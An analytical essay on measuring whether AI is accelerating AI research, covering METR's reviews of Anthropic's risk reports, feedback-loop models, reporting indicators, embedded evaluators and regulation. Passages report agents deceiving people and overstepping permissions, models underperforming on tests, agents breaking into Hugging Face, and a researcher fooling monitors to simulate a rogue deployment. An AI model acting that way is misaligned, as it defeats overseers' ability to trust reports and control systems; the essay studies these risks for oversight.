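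Anthropic used to have firmer evidence for such conclusions. It gave each model a set of research tasks, and a model that failed them could hardly have accelerated research much. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, so the company no longer relies on them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, since the index and the usage records are measurements, but outsiders can see only part of them. The company showed METR some unpublished results of its monitoring for acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

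The threshold is also hard to apply because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the data cannot establish whether the pace has doubled. The part of the increase caused by AI must be smaller than the whole. If AI caused three quarters of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the rule requires evidence that the pace has doubled or evidence that it has not. Anthropic says it does not observe a doubling, and a company with noisy data can say that for a long time. If the rule required evidence that the pace had not doubled, METR's interval would already be too wide to satisfy it. An AI-run organization should choose between these standards before the numbers come in and state how many months "sustained" means. Six months is probably the minimum, given how long it takes to detect a doubling.

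### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A doubling would be serious, but the greater worry is a loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of staff, the compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. Full automation of research isn't enough to cause it, because ideas also become harder to find. Their condition is

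return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

To see where the condition comes from, suppose that better algorithms make training 2.7 times as efficient (2.7, the base of natural logarithms, keeps the arithmetic simple). The resulting models score about 6.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If every point raises research effort by 15%, the 6.5 points together raise it about 2.7-fold. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 2.7 times the effort eventually makes algorithms another 2.7 times as efficient. This second gain equals the first, so if each point raised effort by more than 15%, each round of gains would be larger than the last.

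They estimate that each point has actually raised researchers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. The estimate assumes that AI gave researchers no net help then and makes them four times as productive now, as Anthropic's staff reported. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, although the loop appears to be getting stronger.

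A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, each round produces about 56% of the previous round's gain, so the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. The table applies this formula to several estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

| Gain in researchers' output since early 2025 | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop | Long-run pace of algorithmic progress, relative to no loop |
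|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt) | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 6% | 0.37 | 1.6 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 15% | 1.0 | No limit |

These are upper estimates, because research effort includes experiments as well as researchers' output. Still, they show that a company could exceed Anthropic's threshold while its feedback loop remained far too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

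The result is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on data up to 2023. They also cite a newer estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the requirement drops from 15% to about 7% per point, below their 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If effort grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the requirement rises to about 22%. In a note on the METR website, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR (2026)).

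Their model also ties the gain in research effort per point to spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes into running agents by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 for how much a better model adds to an agent's work. For the gain to reach 15% per point, agents would have to take up half of all research spending with the higher factor, and all of it with the lower one. The factor comes from two older studies of different models, so these shares are rough. But if a developer published its actual share every quarter, outsiders would have a much better idea of how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

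Bottlenecks could weaken the loop before then. AI may be much better at some kinds of improvement than others, and the improvements it is good at may run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. The result would be a growth spurt, which a slope test would register as acceleration until the spurt ended. The best counterargument is a model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), in which bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation that assumes full automation of software research and only 5% automation of other research, growth becomes explosive within six years. But whether automation can advance that quickly in practice is disputed.

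Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills, such as optimizing code, than in the broad skills that make AI useful to the economy. In an AI-run hospital, for example, the system would keep getting better at improving its own software while its diagnoses stayed the same. A single capability index would average the two and could hide the gap that matters most to patients.

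### A higher level or a faster rate

Naam argues that AI has raised the level of what developers produce without raising the rate at which AI improves. This is easily consistent with the growth in code and experiments. If agents double a laboratory's research effort and their contribution then stays at that level, progress speeds up for a while but returns to its old pace as ideas get harder to find. Under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, the laboratory's algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been without agents. If efficiency triples each year, this is a permanent lead of less than eight months. The industry's best scores have grown steadily since 2024 even as agent use rose sharply, which is good evidence for Naam's view.

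The best reply is that AI's help has not stopped at one doubling. If each new model raises research effort again, the laboratory gets a series of lifts, and regular lifts amount to a faster rate. METR's figures for Anthropic fit this better than a single lift, because the faster pace covers several generations of models, some of them missing from the public record Naam relies on. But the figures cover one company and about a year. If Anthropic's pace falls back towards 15 points a year while its use of agents levels off, Naam's account will look right. If the pace falls while agent use keeps climbing, the work that AI can't speed up has become the limit.

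## Reading the output measures and the spending share together

When an organization tests its models, logs their use and rates their tasks, these measures will often disagree. An overseer also needs to know whether at least one of them would change if the organization improved its AI without changing the spending share. The table covers six such improvements.

| How the AI improves | What would show it first | How soon | What would miss it |
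|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | When the next model finishes training | Agent hours, version counts |
| Better training data from ordinary work | Tasks sampled from every department | Within weeks, before any model trains on the data | Task ratings that cover only the research department |
| Cheaper compute | Arithmetic operations used each month | Within a month | Agent hours, task ratings |
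| Research by agents, booked as a running cost | Agent logs sorted by purpose | Within days | Test scores, until the research pays off |
| A better scaffold from a product team | Tests with the working scaffold | At the next scheduled test | Tests of the bare model, version counts |
| Training moved to a smaller model or rented chips | A log of every training run | When the run starts | Tests of the main model, records of chip purchases |

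Every row has a measure that would change, so an organization that kept all these records could in principle detect improvements that don't show up in its accounts. Logs and sampled tasks change as soon as agents do the work, but they can't establish that the AI got better, because the work may fail. Tests can establish that, but only after the work has improved the AI.

Like the accounts, the logs and samples also depend on someone correctly recording what the work was for. If an agent tags a job as claims processing when its real purpose is to produce training data, the sample will be as wrong as the ledger. Test scores don't depend on labels, so they are the best safeguard against mislabelled work. The tests should include some AI research tasks, even at an organization without a research department.

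### When the measures disagree

If the spending share stays flat while capability improves faster, the organization's AI may be improving itself through work that the accounts record elsewhere. Or the organization may have benefited from cheaper chips or copied methods that a competitor published. Anthropic is the closest real case because extra training compute did not cause the faster rise in its test scores, although its spending share isn't public. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

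METR reached this estimate after 11 weeks with confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Overseers with less access could ask engineers to list the changes behind the latest gain, remove those the organization's own agents made, and test again, on a small training run if necessary. If most of the gain disappears, the agents were responsible for it. If most of the gain remains, AI may still have caused it by helping people make their changes faster.

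To learn whether the gain will lead to further gains, the organization can test how good each version is at improving AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive gain as a system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. The organization could give its old and new systems the same training program and have each cut its running time by 10%. If the old system needs 400 agent-hours and the new one 250, the new one is better at improving AI. Both must start from the same program, because a program that engineers have already optimized is harder to speed up.

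A rising spending share with flat capability can have ordinary causes, such as more expensive chips, security monitoring or a failed training run. Timing can also explain it. Training runs at leading developers can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), so the money may appear in the accounts a quarter before anyone can test the result. But the agents may also be buying research that benefits nobody, or the AI may have improved in ways the tests can't measure.

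When spending rises but test scores stay flat, a count of arithmetic operations would rule out a price rise as the cause, and testing again after the training run ends would rule out a delay. If the scores are still flat, the overseer can compare them with the agents' success in daily work. When agents are finishing more of their real tasks unaided, the test has probably become too easy or the model is scoring low on purpose. If neither test scores nor daily work improves, the research is failing.

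OpenAI's internal use of agents grew very quickly, while its best scores rose at the industry's usual rate up to September 2026. The company reports that use by the researcher at the 90th percentile more than doubled between September and October, to $23,000 a day at list prices. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours also rose, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

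One explanation is that AI research is getting harder and the agents are offsetting the added difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Another is that a feedback loop has begun but is still too weak to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible.

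If each new model brought a gain 5% larger than the previous model's, for instance, the gain would be only 22% larger after four models. Most capability indices are too imprecise to show a change of that size.

To tell these explanations apart, the organization needs to know how much slower it would be without its agents. OpenAI got a rough answer by surveying researchers about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If progress is steady despite a benefit that large, agents may be compensating for harder research. But these are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and withdrawing agents from a few randomly chosen teams for a month would be a better test.

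Releases can also slow down while internal scores rise. A company may be keeping its best models for its own research, which is more likely if automated research becomes important to its competitive advantage, according to the expert workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Unreleased models seem to be very useful inside Anthropic. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

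But a company may also delay a release for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model goes beyond its permitted tasks too often to be released to customers, the company also has reason to keep it away from the code that trains its successor. An overseer should therefore ask what share of the company's research agents run on the unreleased model, and under what restrictions. If the company isn't using the model internally, caution is probably the reason for the delay.

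### A firm that rents its model

Different measures are useful for an organization that rents its model. In this invented example, a firm settles warranty claims for appliance makers. AI agents do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions, using a model rented from a developer. Every quarter, the firm tests its AI on the same 1,000 difficult claims.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
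| Rented model | Old | Old | New | New |
| Spending share | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of agent hours spent on the agents' own tools and memory | 3% | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Score with a basic, fixed scaffold | 50% | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| Score with the working scaffold | 56% | 63% | 78% | 84% |
| Score of the old model with the current working scaffold | 56% | 63% | 65% | 68% |

In the third quarter, the firm switches to a better model from the same developer. The cost of switching raises the spending share, and the score with the basic scaffold jumps by 16 points. Most of that quarter's improvement comes from the developer. The firm's own agents rewrite their tools and add lessons from past claims to their memory throughout the year, but neither row records this. An overseer who had only those two rows would wrongly conclude that the firm's AI improved itself only in the third quarter.

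The model in the last row never changes, so any rise beyond chance comes from improvements to the tools and memory, which add 12 points over the year. The new model would score 71% with the first-quarter tools, so the same improvements add 13 points to it. The firm's total gain was 28 points, so slightly less than half came from self-improvement and the rest from the developer's new model.

A model that anyone can download and keep would be a safer reference, because the developer may withdraw the old model. The test claims should come from another firm, so that they aren't already in the agents' memory.

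This kind of self-improvement may benefit customers. Suppose the agents divide all their time between claims and their own tools, and the share of hours for claims falls from 97% to 88%. The firm then settles more claims in total only if the new tools let agents settle over 10% more per hour, since 97 ÷ 88 is about 1.10. If the gain is 20%, customers benefit. If it is 5%, the tools take more time than they save, although the firm may still settle more claims later if the agents stop working on the tools.

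The difference between testing the model and testing the firm matches a distinction in Paleka's *Four views of AI automation*. The model view covers what a model can do alone, for which time horizons are a suitable measure. The researcher view covers how productive people are with AI tools, as in METR's trials. The laboratory view covers how a whole organization trains models, hires people and moves resources to whatever is slowing it down. Paleka considers this view the most important because a laboratory that becomes more productive directly improves its ability to raise its productivity further. A more productive researcher mostly makes better models, and only rarely speeds up their own work directly.

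Paleka knew of no public studies that took the laboratory view, although METR's assessment of Anthropic has since come close. He expects the researcher view to disappear as models take over more of the decisions, and the model and laboratory measures to converge. That is plausible for a company that trains its own models. In the warranty firm, though, the two measures could stay far apart, because the developer controls the model while the firm's agents control everything around it. The firm's overseers should test the whole working system and also keep the bare model's score, so they can subtract the developer's contribution.

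### Why the measures arrive late

Most of these measures change only after the AI has improved. Suppose agents write better training code in January. The next training run uses it from February to May, and testing lasts until early June. If the overseer then needs half a year of new models to confirm that the pace has doubled, it won't have confirmation until December. Agent logs would have recorded the work in January, but nobody could have known then that it mattered. Staff numbers may change even later, because a company can sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires.

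A review can take months even when the reviewer has good access. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out almost four months after that date, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training newer models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered in the report was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

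A delay of this kind matters more if progress keeps accelerating. Chan, Winter and co-authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, calculate what could happen if AI did all AI research. They start from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, and they average estimates of how much progress additional research effort has brought in three areas of AI. On those figures, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level in about 17 months.

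Under the same assumptions, the pace of progress would first double after about nine and a half months. The next doubling would take less than five months, and the one after that less than two and a half. Six months after the first doubling, progress would be more than five times as fast as at the start. A slope test would probably detect this sooner than a single, steady doubling, because a growing change is easier to see, but the organization would still have little time to act on the result.

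The calculation ignores shortages of compute and data, and the estimates behind it are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the range includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. The estimates also mostly leave out gains from better scaffolds and from training after the first stage, and including them could make the acceleration stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* raises a similar concern about delay, warning that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

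### Automating the last bottleneck

Chan and colleagues warn that their metrics might hardly move when AI takes over the last task that holds research back. Suppose AI does 90% of a laboratory's research, measured by the time it used to take, and does it 20 times as fast as people did. The other 10% of the time went to choosing research directions, which people still do at the old speed, so the whole process runs about seven times as fast as before. If AI then takes over choosing directions and does that 20 times as fast too, the whole process runs 20 times as fast as it did originally, almost triple the pace before this last change.

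An index like Anthropic's could barely register this. It covers 378 specific categories of work, and if each counts equally, moving one to a higher automation level changes the total by about a quarter of a percentage point. The spending share might not change at all. Capability scores would eventually show the faster pace, but with the delay that all tests have.

An organization can prepare by identifying the tasks that still hold its research back and tracking them separately from the average. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run models. An average would hide that difference, and it would hide even more if the remaining weakness were coming up with new ideas.

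*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the published method's gain. This suggests that inventing new methods was still a bottleneck in October 2026. However, the test covers only one invention, and the score could rise quickly with the next models. A jump on a test like this would be a much more urgent warning than a few more points on a general automation index.

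### Why the same data may not settle the argument

Even complete data might not settle whether an explosive acceleration is coming. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the question in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed.

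In one scenario, each gain in automation speeds up the next until AI does all the research and capability explodes. In another, automation also keeps rising, but extra research yields too little and capability levels off. In a third, progress stays limited by tasks that AI can't do. In the last, which the report calls the expanding pie, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress still requires new kinds of contribution from people.

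Sceptics and people who expect fast progress can explain away the same evidence. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software that engineers will soon fix. If AI automates many tasks quickly, the second person expects still faster progress, and the sceptic replies that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Both would probably also explain away METR's finding that there was no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next year. Toner and colleagues point out that a bottleneck nobody has observed may not exist or may not yet have begun to matter.

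Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a note on METR's website, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without any people. They therefore prefer to ask how strong the feedback is, which gives the two sides a quantity to debate.

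The workshop still recommended collecting evidence, and the report groups its proposed indicators by what they measure.

| Group | Timing | Marked as especially valuable | Other indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI abilities | May give early warning | Long tasks; messy tasks; learning new facts and skills while working | |
| Tests of AI research skills | May give early warning | | Engineering; running experiments; generating ideas; strategy and leadership |
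| Signs inside AI companies | May lag | Size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate to AI; measured pace of research; researchers' impressions | Division of R&D spending; hiring patterns; kinds of tasks in research; gap between internal and public models |

Long tasks, the measured pace of research and researchers' impressions were marked as both valuable and easy to collect. The division of spending was not marked as especially valuable or easy to collect, but it could still help. For instance, if a company spent more compute on experiments designed by AI than on those designed by people, that would suggest its managers trusted the AI's judgement.

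Toner and colleagues argue for collecting the indicators because existing evidence is insufficient and depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. They also describe how research could accelerate enormously inside a company while outsiders notice little until the resulting AI begins to operate in the world. Overseers can want earlier notice of that even if they disagree on a forecast.

Some indicators can also distinguish the four pictures as events unfold, even if not in advance. In the expanding-pie picture, we should see researchers keep taking on work that fits none of last year's task categories. If progress depends on a few tasks that AI can't do, the same tasks should stay with people year after year while the pace of capability gains hardly changes. If research yields too little, people should have less and less left to do, but capability gains should slow anyway. In an explosion,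 the list of human tasks would shrink while gains sped up. An organization could begin recording which tasks people still do and how fast capabilities improve long before it knows which picture is right.

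## Who takes the measurements and who can check them

Today, the organization whose AI is improving usually keeps the records of that improvement. Anthropic chooses the tests in its capability index, holds its agents' logs, and has Claude rate how much of the research Claude leads. In an AI-run organization, the AI would do all of this. The agents that write the training code might also schedule the tests, store the results and draft the summary that overseers read. That summary can mislead overseers even if no agent intends to deceive them. An agent that picks 20 examples from a million log entries leaves out almost everything, and overseers can't tell from its summary whether the omissions matter.

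### Reasons to report too much or too little

Companies gain from appearing to improve quickly. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results and leave out weak ones, because strong results help with marketing and recruiting. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to review its data.

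The same figures can cause trouble with regulators and the public. Chan and colleagues expect public concern about unemployment or an uncontrollable acceleration if a company's tests show that AI does research better without people. An AI-run hospital could, in the same month, want to report large gains to its funder to get a bigger AI budget and small gains to a regulator deciding how much of the work its AI may do. The funder and the regulator can protect themselves with little effort by comparing the figures they receive.

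A measure also tends to become less reliable once decisions depend on it (Goodhart's law). Suppose a health ministry cuts the hospital's AI budget whenever the AI's test score rises by more than 10 points in a year. The hospital could stay under the limit by testing with an old scaffold or scoring every doubtful answer as a failure. Either choice might be defensible, so the ministry would struggle to prove that the hospital was gaming the rule.

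Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling, so a company that chose its method after seeing the results could report a figure above or below that threshold.

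People can also disagree about whether a company has crossed its threshold. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic said it had not observed a sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November, after reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Newer models explain part of the difference. Under the policy, Anthropic makes the official decision, and Sam McCandlish has promised that the company will publish its own analysis of where it stands.

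The AI itself may distort the results, because models can recognize many tests and may underperform on them.

### METR's review of a risk report

The most detailed public check on a developer's claims about automated research is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for other fields.

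Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Comparisons in which nobody thought Opus 4.6 could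 do the job, while a few people thought Mythos Preview might, use an Opus 4.6 figure that changed after Anthropic questioned the dissenters.

METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer option covered everything from 0% to 50%. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, because developers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI helped them. It was especially sceptical of employees' guesses about what a model they had hardly used might do with better tools.

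METR considered the small sample and the wording less serious problems. If one researcher in ten thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for more dangerous models, and its introduction called the survey a main input for deciding whether the model had reached that level. One table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do. Following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could have the same effect, although METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic put strong pressure on them.

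The argument also had a weakness that a perfect survey would not have fixed, because a model that can't replace every researcher may still speed up research dramatically. METR's example is an AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the research direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to give evidence that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

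METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of customer use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's published evidence. An outside reviewer of an AI-run organization that never releases its models would have neither independent tests nor public use to rely on.

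METR gave Anthropic a chance to respond before publication, sending it a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then wrote a second version of the review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to clarify that one person had not directly answered and add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements. METR still objected to the answer options and the reasoning. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%", and suggested that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to its research.

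Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but its agreement with METR gave it the power to stop publication. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions only. A reader can learn little from the absence of critical reviews if the company can block them.

The next risk report, in August, still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with less confidence, because the best tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so and thought it should next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

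### The Frontier Risk Report

In May, METR also published a wider study, its first Frontier Risk Report. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

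In one test of the records that overseers would depend on, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and planning. If they had, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An AI-run organization should therefore save its agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and store both where the agents can't change them.

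METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. This is reason enough not to trust an agent's report that it succeeded, even when the agent has no stake in how fast the organization's AI seems to be improving.

METR designed the study to be repeatable. Most outside assessments examine one model at its public release, but this one covered whatever the companies were using internally during a given period.

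### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing the finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

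Anthropic gave its first details of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the spring review.

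Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

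OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Company and assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data or model design; narrow redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
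| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | Only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

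NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to do anything.

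Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If a researcher mentioned that agents now choose most of the experiments, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement. That would still be a useful warning if refusals became frequent.

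Staff also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could easily make other employees more cautious.

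OpenAI's first assessments cover how its models behave and how well its safeguards work, not how fast the models improve or how much of the improvement comes from AI. METR's 11-week study of acceleration at Anthropic was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. No comparable outside study of OpenAI exists, so readers have to take its figures on agent use and success rates largely on trust.

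Access also doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Overseers of an AI-run organization would have the same problem every quarter. If they rented their analysis agents from the developer that supplied the organization's model, those agents might well miss the same problems as the organization's own AI.

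### What the law asks for

Developers have agreed to most of this scrutiny voluntarily. In a January 2026 report, Toner and colleagues single out two sets of transparency rules, California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and conclude that both do little to make signs of automated AI research public. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers, which could reveal information that no company would publish. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, may not cover models that a developer uses internally outside the EU.

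A law meant to detect self-improvement would have to ask for something like this:

| Indicator | What an organization would have to report |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Scores on fixed dates for every model in internal use, with the working scaffold |
| New versions | The date on which each model first does internal work, even if the organization never releases it |
| Internal use | Agents' hours by purpose, and the share of their changes that a person reviewed |
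| Spending share | Compute by activity, in physical units |

The same list can serve as a test for New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and later laws. A duty that begins at public release would not cover models used only internally, and a duty to report accidents would not cover self-improvement that causes no accidents.

Mandatory reporting has drawbacks, however. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that AI companies had been quite willing to share information informally. Under a strict legal duty, a company might let its lawyers decide what to share. The law could also keep requiring indicators that are no longer useful, such as scores on a saturated test. Legislators could reduce this second problem by specifying the reporting dates and covered models in the law itself and letting an agency update the list of indicators.

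### Confidential reports and the case for secrecy

Developers' main objection to publishing more is that the information could help competitors or criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. McCandlish argues that publishing what drives Anthropic's speed-up would help others go faster. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a faster race could increase the risks that METR studies.

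This is a good reason to keep methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding the pace of progress. Competitors learn little about how to train a model from knowing that Anthropic's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish that figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public still can't check the figure, and that METR accepts that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

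Confidential reporting would at least let a government check the measurements. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for such reporting, and suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, the division of compute, and the capital share. Toner and colleagues propose detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. In the United States, developers can already report voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to demand more. But an office that held every developer's figures would be an attractive target for spies.

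Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect the data as industry-wide totals, which would hide each company's figures but could also hide an acceleration at one company. If one of five developers doubles its pace and the others stay the same, the average pace rises by only 20%. Totals also protect confidentiality less when there are few companies, because each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the rest. A regulator should see each company's numbers separately, and could publish the largest increase without naming the company.

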